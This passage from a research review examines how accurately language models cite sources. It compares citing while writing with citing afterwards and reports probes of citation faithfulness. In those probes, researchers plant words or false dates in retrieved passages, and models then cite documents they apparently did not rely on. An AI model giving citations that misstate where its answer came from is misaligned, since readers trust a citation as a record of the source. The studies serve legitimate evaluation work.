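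Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the method on realistic text, using document titles as identifiers. It mostly failed. They then added synthetic exercises in both directions. Some name a document and ask about its contents, and others ask for an answer that combines several documents and cites their titles. The table gives citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented documents |
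|---|---|---|---|---|
| No identifiers | 20.0 | 5.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Title at the end of each chunk | 24.1 | 8.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Title after each fact | 20.5 | 11.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| With synthetic exercises | 30.9 | 29.3 | 32.6 | 24.4 |

Scores on Wikipedia start high because its titles are easy to guess. For example, the article about the Eiffel Tower is called "Eiffel Tower". Without this training, GPT-4.1 scored 23.0 on Wikipedia and zero on web pages and scientific papers.

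The exercises improved citation a great deal, but roughly two out of three citations were still wrong. The exercises also added seven times as much text as the original documents contained. This extra training is done only once, and afterwards the model cites without a search, whereas the retrieval system used for comparison read about 130 times as many tokens per question. Precision was still rising when the researchers increased the exercises to 16 times the original text.

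The model with source-aware training did better than retrieval when the search results were poor, but worse when they were good. Combining the two generally worked best. Source-aware training may therefore become a useful fallback, but it doesn't remove the need for search, especially since a model can't cite anything published after its training.

Most readers don't need the training document. A reader who wants to confirm who built a tower can use any reliable page. The training document matters more to someone investigating a copyright claim or trying to find the bad source behind a repeated error.

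### Tracing an answer to its training data from outside

An investigator with access to the training data can also search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this across trillions of tokens. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method starts from each word of the output, finds the longest stretch that also occurs in the training data, and discards stretches that lie inside longer ones. A match proves that the words were in the data, but any change of wording breaks it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the method on code with renamed variables. Longer snippets broke up into short fragments that many files shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

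In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) measured how well other methods work when the wording differs. They wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and trained nine open models further on them, so they knew which article each fact came from. They then asked the models short questions and tried to trace each answer back to its article. The collection also contained decoys, which kept an article's topic and much of its wording but lacked the facts needed for the answer.

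The table shows how often the right article, or a rewritten version of it, appeared among a method's top ten. The first column takes the best of 11 standard search methods for each model and type of question. The second is a ranking model that the researchers trained on answers with known sources:

| Type of question | Best standard search | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 77.2 |
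| Inside a role-play | 42.9 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 59.2 |
| With many words replaced | 39.1 | 44.4 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 52.2 |

The trained ranking model missed the source almost a quarter of the time, even with a plain question and a list of ten candidates. Every method failed on indirect questions, perhaps partly because the models answered them less well. Real investigations would be harder, since few outsiders have a company's complete training data, and it would contain far more documents. The researchers also warn that a high rank is evidence that a document supports an answer but doesn't prove that the document caused it. Because the methods rank whole documents, an investigator still has to find the relevant sentence.

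## Which approach gives more accurate citations

The arguments for citing while writing and for citing afterwards both sound plausible, but few researchers have compared the two on the same questions. Saxena and colleagues ran a broad comparison and recommend citing afterwards for most high-stakes uses, but their results support that advice less clearly than they suggest in their summary.

### Eight methods on four datasets

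Saxena and colleagues compared citing while writing with citing afterwards, testing four kinds of method for each. Two were simple prompts, one with retrieved passages and one without. The third was a fine-tuned model. They used LongCite-8B for citing while writing and CiteBART, which predicts missing citations in scientific papers, for citing afterwards. The fourth was a multi-step system. For citing while writing, they used CoT Citation, which retrieves evidence and has the model reason step by step towards a cited answer. For citing afterwards, they used Citation-Enhanced Generation. Every method except CiteBART ran on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024.

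The questions came from ALCE and from LongBench-Cite, which supplies much longer documents. The researchers added REASONS, a set of sentences from scientific papers that need a citation, and FEVER, a large set of factual claims. In this table, "correctness" is the F1 score against a reference list of citations:

| Dataset | Method | Correctness, while writing | Correctness, afterwards | Coverage, while writing | Coverage, afterwards |
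|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | Multi-step | 20.5 | 42.2 | 37.2 | 74.8 |
| ALCE | Simple retrieval | 31.9 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 62.0 |
| LongBench-Cite | Multi-step | 12.1 | 11.5 | 65.2 | 78.2 |
| LongBench-Cite | Simple retrieval | 16.7 | 9.3 | 57.7 | 78.0 |
| REASONS | Multi-step | 27.2 | 25.9 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| REASONS | Simple retrieval | 28.2 | 27.2 | 80.2 | 81.4 |
| FEVER | Multi-step | 93.7 | 76.6 | 27.2 | 74.4 |
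| FEVER | Simple retrieval | 76.9 | 67.1 | 70.2 | 75.4 |

The advice to cite afterwards draws mainly on the multi-step systems. On ALCE, the post-hoc system had about twice the correctness and twice the coverage of the generation-time system. On FEVER, CoT Citation gave no wrong citations, but its coverage was only 27%. (The paper's main text gives the post-hoc system's correctness on FEVER as 75%, slightly below the figure in its table.) Saxena and colleagues see a trade-off between coverage and precision. They recommend citing afterwards when people have to check an answer against several documents and need as many of its sources as possible, and citing during generation for tasks such as strict claim verification, where precision matters most.

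The simple retrieval methods allow a closer comparison because both approaches used the same model and the same kind of search. Generation-time citation was more correct on three of the four datasets, by 1 to 10 points, while post-hoc citation was 2 points ahead on ALCE. The argument for post-hoc citation is therefore its coverage, which was higher on all four datasets.

It isn't clear what coverage measures. Saxena and colleagues define it as the proportion of reference citations present in the response, which is also the definition of recall. Yet CoT Citation had a recall of 88% on FEVER and a coverage of 27%, while Citation-Enhanced Generation had a recall of 32% on ALCE and a coverage of 75%. One caption uses the term "entailed coverage", so an entailment model may be involved, but the paper doesn't describe how. Without that description, we can't tell how much an extra 40 points of coverage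 would help a reader.

Two annotators from a university library also rated 100 responses for each method on each dataset. The cited sources backed every claim in 78% of post-hoc responses and 69% of generation-time ones. The annotators recorded invented citations in 37% and 41% respectively, but they also counted any source outside the reference collection as invented. The two post-hoc figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% of post-hoc responses were fully supported but contained an "invented" citation. The paper gives these ratings only as averages over all methods and datasets, so they can't show how the closely matched pairs compared.

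### What differed besides timing

Each dataset suited one of the two approaches, and the researchers adapted it for the other. On FEVER, the post-hoc methods attached a citation to a fixed claim, and the generation-time methods wrote out the claim with a citation. On REASONS, the generation-time methods rewrote a given sentence and chose a source from a list of titles. The model did not have to decide what to say in either case, so the 94% on FEVER is weak evidence about how accurately a model cites sources while composing an answer. ALCE and LongBench-Cite do require the model to compose an answer, and with simple retrieval, each approach does better on one of them.

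The multi-step systems are a poor test of whether it is better to cite during generation or afterward. CoT Citation did much worse on ALCE than a simple prompt with retrieved passages, so it is far from the best example of generation-time citation. Citation-Enhanced Generation can search again for every sentence of its draft, and its lead on ALCE may come from the extra searching. Speed also depends on the method. CoT Citation took 17 seconds per question on ALCE, against 6 for the post-hoc system, but with simple retrieval the generation-time method was faster, at 6.5 seconds against 9.

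Retrieval usually made a bigger difference than the timing of citation. On FEVER, it raised correctness from 27% to 77% for generation-time citation and from 21% to 67% for post-hoc citation. Saxena and colleagues conclude that citation quality depends mainly on retrieval, but on ALCE, post-hoc citation had 88% correctness and perfect precision without retrieval, and only 34% correctness with it.

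They do not explain this. Perhaps the version without retrieval received only passages from the reference list, which would have made a wrong citation almost impossible. The published prompt for this version also has the model write an answer and insert the citations in one response, which is hard to distinguish from citing while writing.

The comparison also leaves out models trained to cite with reinforcement learning. LongCite, the only model in it trained to cite as it writes, was tested on two datasets and was less correct on both than a Llama model that was given retrieved passages but not trained to cite. Other training has worked much better. Huang, Wu and colleagues raised a 7B model's citation precision on ASQA by about 60 points, and a gain of that size could easily reverse the differences between the two approaches here. The recommendation to cite afterwards is reasonable for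 someone with a small model not trained to cite and questions like ALCE's, but the evidence doesn't support it much beyond that.

### The right document and the wrong passage

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026) presents FullCite, a framework for more precise citations. The model follows each claim with a document identifier and a passage copied word for word from that document. The paper compares three ways to get this output.

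The first is a prompt that asks for it. The second is restricted decoding, in which software limits what the model can write at each step:

1. The software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document identifier or a passage.
2. Before each token, it rules out every token that would break the format. Inside a passage, it allows only tokens that continue some stretch of the cited document.
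3. If the model gets stuck, it starts the answer again with more randomness, up to three times. After that it returns a message that it cannot answer from the documents.

If the model starts quoting the Eiffel Tower notice with "The east", the next word must be "staircase", because no other word follows "The east" in the notice. This constraint guarantees an exact quote, but it can't make the model choose the right sentence.

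The third strategy lets the model write freely and then repairs its quotes. The software compares a faulty quote with passages in the cited document by their Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words they share divided by the total number of distinct words in both. If the model writes "The east staircase closes for repainting from 3 to 14 May" where the notice has "painting", the two sentences share 10 of their 12 distinct words, a similarity of 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.7, so the software substitutes the original sentence. Yeginbergen and colleagues call this strategy "posthoc", although the model chooses its sources as it writes.

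Their baseline, Generate-then-Retrieve, is truly post-hoc. Gemma-3-12B writes an answer without citations, and a search then matches it to sentences in the supplied documents. The table gives F1 scores for documents and passages, with the document score first:

| Writer | Strategy | ASQA | BioASQ | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Prompt | 33.9 / 12.8 | 58.1 / 6.2 | 56.4 / 5.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Restricted decoding | 74.6 / 55.1 | 43.4 / 17.4 | 65.8 / 27.2 |
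| Qwen3-8B | Quote repair | 81.0 / 61.9 | 49.3 / 24.2 | 53.9 / 28.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Prompt | 18.2 / 12.4 | 36.6 / 28.8 | 42.2 / 16.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Restricted decoding | 39.4 / 30.0 | 38.9 / 20.8 | 56.1 / 27.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Quote repair | 53.2 / 41.8 | 43.4 / 20.9 | 44.2 / 30.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Generate-then-Retrieve | 93.7 / 75.1 | 47.4 / 16.8 | 82.5 / 32.7 |

Every strategy was better at finding documents than passages. GenProve has the same weakness, with an F1 of 92% for documents alone and 51% for complete triples. But the document scores here are a weak measure of whether a model can tell a good source from a bad one. ASQA has an average of 1.6 documents per question, so models have little to choose from. BioASQ, a biomedical set, has five, and apparently all five are relevant. If so, a model that cites any two of them gets a precision of 100%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of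 57%. The models often stopped early, and 82% of BioASQ citations pointed to the first two documents.

With Gemma as the writer, the table gives a nearly fair comparison between citing while writing and citing afterwards. Citing afterwards was far better on ASQA, slightly better at finding passages on ExpertQA, and worse at finding them on BioASQ. Part of its lead on ASQA may come from formatting problems, since about 40% of the attempts to cite while writing used up their retries there, and the search used to cite afterwards doesn't depend on correct formatting.

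ReClaim, a generation-time method that trains separate models to write claims and evidence, had the best passage score on BioASQ, 44.0, when it used Qwen. With Gemma, it scored only 10.3.

A citation with a low passage score can still be good. GPT-5.4, acting as judge, gave all the strategies high average marks for support, so presumably many passages supported their claims without being the ones in the reference. For ASQA and ExpertQA, GPT-5.4-mini extracted the reference passages and the researchers then corrected them, so the passage scores on these datasets partly measure agreement with another model's choices.

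### How accurate current models are

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models, most of them recent, on 222 synthetic questions about heart disease and diabetes. For each question, one model chose sections from four clinical guidelines, and all 14 models answered from those sections. Each model had to follow every claim with a short, exact quote. A program checked the wording of the quotes, and a judge model decided whether they supported every detail of the claim.

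The next table shows eight of the models. All figures are percentages of a model's claims:

| Model | With an exact quote | Fully supported | Fully supported, revised prompt | Fully supported or completed by a later search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 88.6 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 88.2 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 92.3 |
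| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 45.8 | 88.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 30.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 8.3 | 29.3 |

The stronger models rarely cited something irrelevant. For over 97% of Opus 5's claims, the quotes gave at least partial support, but they often left out a detail of the claim. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks' gestation. Its quote covered the aspirin and the dose but not when to start. Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, which explains some of the gap in support. But even among claims shorter than 25 words, the quotes fully supported 59% of Opus 5's and 81% of GPT-5.4's.

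Much of the shortfall came from the original prompt, which asked for a short passage. Asking instead for a passage that supports every point of the claim raised Opus 5's score by 17 points. The largest difference in correctness between the matched retrieval methods in Saxena and colleagues' study was about 10 points, so a comparison of two citation methods can mislead if one method has a slightly better prompt.

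The last column shows the results of a small test of citing while writing and then checking afterwards. When a claim's quotes left out a detail, DeepSeek V4 Flash searched the same guideline sections for the missing evidence. For Opus 5, it found a quote for 92% of these claims, which raised the total to 85.1%. This is promising, but a program checked only that the new quotes were exact, and no judge confirmed that they supported the missing details. A model told to find evidence will usually return something, and the recovery rate was at least 87% for every model, including the weakest.

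The exact percentages are uncertain. Over three runs, Opus 5 averaged 41.2% full support and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%. The judge agreed well with two of the researchers on 70 cases, but a different judge, Grok 4.3, was stricter with every model. The test was also easier than ordinary use, because the questions came from the guidelines and so the documents contained the answers.

Citation accuracy is harder to determine for open-ended research. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites two benchmarks that measure it. On DeepResearch Bench, which checks whether the cited page supports the claim, accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, which uses tasks from real Perplexity users, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable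 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on factual hallucinations and on DRACO, but none specifically on citation accuracy.

In deep-research systems, citations can also go wrong before the final answer. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three open systems in which several agents search, take notes and pass them on. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose in the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The researchers then gave the orchestrator original snippets instead of another agent's notes and told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose by 5% and precision by 3 to 7 points, with no change in when the system cites.

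Some findings about small or old models no longer apply to the best ones. FullCite's quote repair helped Qwen3-8B a lot on ASQA, but Opus 5 copied all 1,065 of its quotes correctly with no restriction on its decoding, so there would be nothing to repair. Invented references have also become rarer in some model families. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, though Claude Haiku 4.5, also a recent model, was at the high end of the range.

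Large models, like small ones, have difficulty citing all the evidence a claim needs. It is unknown whether the two approaches compare the same way in larger models, because the side-by-side tests used models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. A stronger model should be better at both writing and checking, but one skill could improve more than the other.

### A fair comparison

To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would start with two copies of one model, one that cites while writing and one that cites finished answers. Researchers would test each copy at three stages of training:

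| | Prompt only | After supervised fine-tuning | After GRPO as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites while writing | W₀ | W₁ | W₂ |
| Cites a finished answer | P₀ | P₁ | P₂ |

If each symbol is a citation score, W₂ − P₂ measures the effect of timing after full training. The difference (W₂ − W₀) − (P₂ − P₀) measures how much more training helps the writer than the checker. Both copies would need the same training examples and citation reward. The middle column matters because supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of GenProve's gain in provenance F1.

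Choi and colleagues follow part of this design with ATTRICITE. They compared their model before and after GRPO training, using the same prompts, search index and action limit, and averaged three runs for each test item. The comparison covers only two cells of the table because they did not include a matched supervised version and their task was always to cite existing text.

Both approaches must also use the same documents. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) uses a frozen collection and a fixed retriever so that scores are reproducible and comparable. In a test of timing, the post-hoc copy should also get no extra searches, because otherwise a gain could come from either the timing or the additional documents. Being able to search again is an advantage of citing afterwards, but it should be tested separately.

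Equal compute is harder to arrange because a second pass has to read the documents again. The fairest solution is to let the writer spend as many tokens reasoning before it chooses a citation as the second pass uses. The instructions to both copies should also be equally strict about how much of a claim the evidence must cover.

People who don't know which version of the model produced a citation should rate at least a sample, and any automatic judge should differ from the one used in training. Precision and recall need separate figures, alongside a measure of how complete the answers are, since a model can improve its citations by leaving out facts that are hard to support. The test also needs enough questions to detect a difference between versions. If the difference in F1 has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions, detecting an average difference of 3 points takes about (2.8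 × 30 / 3)² ≈ 780 questions, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power.

The two copies will still write different answers, and some answers are easier to cite than others. Researchers can control for this by removing the citations from the writer's answers and having the post-hoc copy cite the same sentences. If the writer's own citations are still more accurate, the writer must have had useful information that the post-hoc copy did not get from the text and documents alone.

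## Whether a citation shows what the model used

Even a fair comparison of that kind would measure only whether the citations are correct. The model could cite the right passage every time and still take every fact from its weights.

### Right for the wrong reason

The definition of a faithful citation from Wallat and colleagues has three conditions: the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document affected what the model wrote. In their example, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin. Document 1 contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin", and document 2 contains "Berlin has the best night-life". The citation can then come about in three ways:

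- The model takes the answer from document 1 and cites it. The citation is right.
- The model produces the answer from its weights, finds that document 1 agrees, and cites it. The citation is right for the wrong reason.
- The model produces the answer from its weights and cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" occurs there. The citation is wrong.

Only the third case is visible to someone who opens the documents.

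A document can also affect an answer without supporting it. A text that says only that Bonn is no longer the capital might lead a model to answer "Berlin". Citing that text would show what influenced the model, but the citation would not count as faithful because it would fail the second condition.

Wallat and colleagues call post-hoc citations unfaithful "by design". If the model drafted its answer without any documents, every citation added later fails the first condition. If the model did have documents, a later search may pick the one it used, and that citation would meet all three conditions. This would be luck, because the search compares texts and has no information about what influenced the draft. That is not a problem if the system presents its citations only as a check on the answer, but it misleads readers who take them for a record of where the answer came from.

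A citation that a model writes as it generates may or may not show what the model used. The model could draw on its own computation when it cites, but ordinary training doesn't force it to.

The definition is too abstract to apply directly, so Wallat and colleagues derive two tests from it. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, either the answer should change or the model should get it from another source, such as a different document or its own memory. Second, if someone adds an irrelevant document and the answer stays the same, the citations should also stay the same. They ran only the second test because they saw no way to detect a change of source from outside the model.

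### Planting words in another document

The test used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere trained to answer from documents. The model received 1,444 questions that people had typed into a search engine, each with five passages from Wikipedia. Cohere's prompt has the model write its answer first without citations and then with them, so it produces even these generation-time citations after completing a draft.

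The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and attaches citations to short phrases. For "Who played Apollo Creed in Rocky?", it cites documents 1 and 2 for "Carl Weathers".
2. The researchers append that phrase to a document the model did not cite for it.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
4. If the phrase recurs in the new answer, the researchers check whether the model now cites the altered document for it.

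In one case, researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited the speech for the name of the actor in *Rocky*, alongside the two documents it had cited before the change.

The results depended heavily on which kind of document received the phrase:

| Document that received the phrase | Cases | Phrase recurred | Altered document cited | Share of recurring cases | Share of all cases |
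|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Judged relevant by the model but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

The paper gives the shares of recurring cases and summarises them with the claim that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. That claim goes too far. The 57% is how often a planted phrase attracted a citation, and nobody plants phrases in ordinary documents, so it doesn't measure the share of Command R+'s everyday citations that are unfaithful.

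On average, Command R+ also cites about three of its five documents per phrase, so it can add the altered document without dropping a better one.

### What happens without the plant

A model might have cited the altered document anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore subtract the rate at which it does so when the planted words are absent:

attributable rate = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | words absent)

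The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on about 500 questions from each of four datasets. The model received five passages per question and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each sentence in its answer, the researchers took the four consecutive words with the most letters and added them to the end of another passage. They then had the model answer again, found the matching sentence in the new answer, and checked its citation.

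Asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model first cited an article on Heath Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article on Ledger was still among its passages.

The control takes a different value in each version of the experiment:

- For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero. Deleting the planted words restores the original prompt exactly, and the model always picks its most probable token, so it repeats its original answer and citations.
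- For a passage from an unrelated question, the researchers had to measure the control. Models cited the unaltered passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, or 0.2%.
- For a passage that the model already cites for another sentence, the result depends on the counting rule. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers chose the passage for having one.

The next table gives the rates for Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns count only citations attached to the matching sentence, after subtracting the control. The last column counts citations anywhere and subtracts nothing:

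| Dataset | Uncited passage | Unrelated passage | Passage cited elsewhere | Passage cited elsewhere, any citation, no control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% | 84.1% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% | 78.9% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% | 82.0% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% | 89.6% |

In the control, where nothing is planted, the same passages receive a citation every time, so the rates of 79% to 90% in the last column are not evidence of widespread post-rationalization.

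It affects the figures for Command R+ much less. The 57% is for documents the model had not cited, and the control for those is zero as long as the model gives the same output for the same input. The 12% would probably shrink only slightly. For the 55%, Wallat and colleagues describe counting only citations attached to the selected phrase. The figure would be worthless if it included citations anywhere in the answer.

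Khan and Bhuyan also object to discarding answers in which the phrase does not recur. Their four words appeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was planted, so recurrence does not show that planting the phrase had an effect. Excluding answers without the phrase is still a reasonable way to measure how often a repeated phrase gains a new citation, but it raises the rate from 39% to 57% for relevant documents, so filtered and unfiltered figures are not comparable.

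Even 39% is far above Qwen's rates. The models and the planted phrases differ, but Qwen's limit of one citation per sentence probably matters too. Qwen has to give up its original citation to cite the planted text, whereas Command R+ can keep both.

The summary figure of one unfaithful citation in seven holds for NQ and HAGRID, but the rate is one in eleven on QAMPARI, which also uses Wikipedia, and about one in 35 on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages. All five passages came from a single article for over a third of the NQ questions, so the model had little choice of source. Like the 57%, these rates measure how often citations moved after an intervention, and calling those citations "unfaithful" is an interpretation.

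### Agents rewarded for right answers

Khan and Bhuyan ran the same probe on Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents that other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. All three learned to search for information and answer questions, with a reward that depended on whether the final answer was right. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search. The table shows how often each model followed a plant in an uncited passage:

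| Dataset | Before this training | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent clearly improved. R-Search had a higher rate than the original model on every dataset, but only the three-point rise on RAGTruth was statistically significant (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8 points). That result is fragile because it was not significant when the researchers used unrelated passages or counted citations anywhere in the answer.

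The study had about an 80% chance of detecting a change of seven percentage points. On NQ, a drop that large would halve the original rate of 14%. If the agent had reduced the rate to 11%, the study could easily have missed it, so the results are stronger evidence against a large improvement than against a modest one.

The agents had also learned to run several searches before answering, but here they received five fixed passages and could not search. Giving every model the same evidence made the comparison of citations fair, but the agents might cite differently when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model. The researchers could test only the questions that each model answered in the required format, and these may not have been equally hard to cite.

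The three agents differ from the original model in both their rewards and their extra training on search tasks. The study has no model that received supervised training on the same material, so any change could come from that material rather than from reinforcement learning.

Most importantly, none of these agents was rewarded for citing. An agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage got full reward, so there was little reason to expect its citations to become more faithful. The study shows that faithful citation did not appear as a by-product of better answers, but it does not test GenProve or any other model trained to give provenance. Khan and Bhuyan propose a training penalty for citations that follow a plant, and SelfCite already rewards citations according to how much the answer depends on them.

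### How one model decides to cite

Planting uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Van Dort and Heuss instead examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find which parts of the network lead it to add a citation.

The model answered simple questions, each asked twice with a different one-sentence document. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the first document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and the second was a sentence of similar form about something else. The prompt instructed the model to cite the document if it was relevant and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

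Once the model has written "Kampala", it can either open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop. The researchers measured its preference as the difference between the scores it gave these two tokens. They then copied the activation (the numbers the network computes) at one location from one run into the other. This technique, called activation patching, shows how much that location contributes to the decision:

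effect = (patched preference − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

Suppose the preference for citing is +4 in the run with the relevant document and −4 in the run with the irrelevant one. If copying one activation from the first run into the second raises the preference there to 0, the effect is (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, so the patch restores half the difference.

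The most revealing location was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is identical in both runs, but the activation at that word differs because the model has already processed the document. Copying this activation between runs was enough to restore or prevent the citation. The researchers conclude that the model marks a name in the question when the same name has appeared in the document, and that this mark later helps trigger the citation.

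Many other components help produce citations. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, and disrupting a single one in layer 15 removed over 60% of the citation behaviour. But no head could produce a citation alone, and restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30% of the effect.

The researchers also adjusted the output of the components they had found. A 20% increase restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Reducing the output of a smaller set of components by 40% removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. The model's citing can therefore change largely independently of its answers.

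van Dort and Heuss expected a faithful citation to depend heavily on the activation at the answer itself, at "Kampala" in this example. It was not among the most decisive locations, which suggests that the decision to cite can run in parallel with answering. They did not trace how the model produces the answer, however, so they could not check how far the two processes overlap.

In this design, the relevant document contained the name in the question and the irrelevant one did not, so a shared name reliably identified the relevant document. A harder test would use a document such as "Uganda exports coffee", which shares the name but lacks the answer. If the model cited that document when asked for Uganda's capital, that would be much stronger evidence that it relied on a shallow cue.

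The experiment used only one document, so it tested whether a model cites, not which source it chooses. On 6,808 HotpotQA questions with several documents each, the model cited exactly the right set 0.1% of the time. Strengthening the same components raised this to 2.4%, which still leaves the choice between documents mostly unexplained. The study covers one model with eight billion parameters, and larger models or models trained to cite may work differently.

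### Whether following the plant is a mistake

In the planting experiments, a model that cites the altered passage may simply be following its prompt. Khan and Bhuyan told their models to answer only from the numbered passages, and planting put words from the answer into the altered passage. They acknowledge this explanation and say that they did not check by hand how often it applies.

In their own example, the cartoon summary already mentions Batman and the Joker, and it now ends with "Heath Ledger plays the". Many readers would guess that the next word is "Joker". The passage is now weak evidence for the answer, so it is no longer quite irrelevant.

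Obedience to an instruction to use the documents does not explain why the model preferred the cartoon to the article on Ledger, which states outright that he played the Joker in that film. With room for only one citation, a careful writer would keep the better source. Obedience is a better explanation for Command R+, which could cite the altered document as an extra, but it doesn't explain every case, because a speech by Nixon is not evidence about the cast of *Rocky* even if the model was told to use it.

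In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, the published version of their paper, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this objection by distinguishing the statement, such as "Carl Weathers", from the underlying claim that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. An altered document contains the statement but usually not the claim. To check this, they took the cases where the model had cited an altered document and reran the question with only that document. The model produced the original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given documents it had originally cited.

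The gap supports Wallat and colleagues' view that most altered documents lack the claim. But the altered documents did about half as well as the real sources, which is better than the researchers expected. The planted phrase may have served as a hint, or the model may have already known the answer. A run with no documents would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

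A better planted passage would use the same words as the claim but contradict it, such as "Heath Ledger turned down the role of the Joker". A model that only matches words might still cite that passage, while one following the prompt would have no reason to.

The existing results show that a few matching words can attract a citation even when the answer stays the same and a better source is available. But the words alone don't seem to be enough, because both models followed planted words more often in retrieved passages than in unrelated ones, by a wide margin for Command R+. Retrieved passages tend to share names with the question, so the difference would fit the name matching in Llama. It would also fit the innocent explanation, since a phrase about an actor is better evidence in a text about Batman than in one about something else.

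The probe cannot show where the answer came from. After the text was planted, "Heath Ledger" could have come from the article, the cartoon summary or the model's weights. If the answer came from the article both times, the first citation was faithful and the second was not, even though the model never answered from memory.

A citation that doesn't move can also be unfaithful. A model might write every answer from memory and then carefully cite the passage that best supports it. It would never follow a plant, so it would pass the probe perfectly. The share of citations that move is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the share that are unfaithful.

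### Changing the facts in the passages

Abbas and colleagues ran the other test, changing the information in the documents to see whether the answer changed. They looked for a number, usually a date, that appeared in both an answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. They counted the claim as coming from the passages if the model gave the false number, and from memory if it repeated the original.

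In one case, the altered passages gave 1866 as the year the Seljuk Empire was founded, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages. In another, it followed the altered passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out on June 29, 1967.

This test found small shares of claims from memory, between 1.2% and 15.7%, but the share depends on how implausible the false date is. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the date was off by two to five years, 8.2% at 18 to 40 years and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. Answering from memory is reasonable when a passage gives an absurd date, and a model that does so may still rely on passages with believable dates.

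The method is also sensitive to small oversights. In an early version, the researchers changed the text of the passages but left the old dates in the titles, where the model could still read them. Correcting this cut the share for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In about a quarter of its cases, the largest model in the study, Qwen2.5-14B, gave the false date but also included the date from its memory and a warning that the source might be wrong. This is close to Wallat and colleagues' recommendation that a model acknowledge its own memory as a source.

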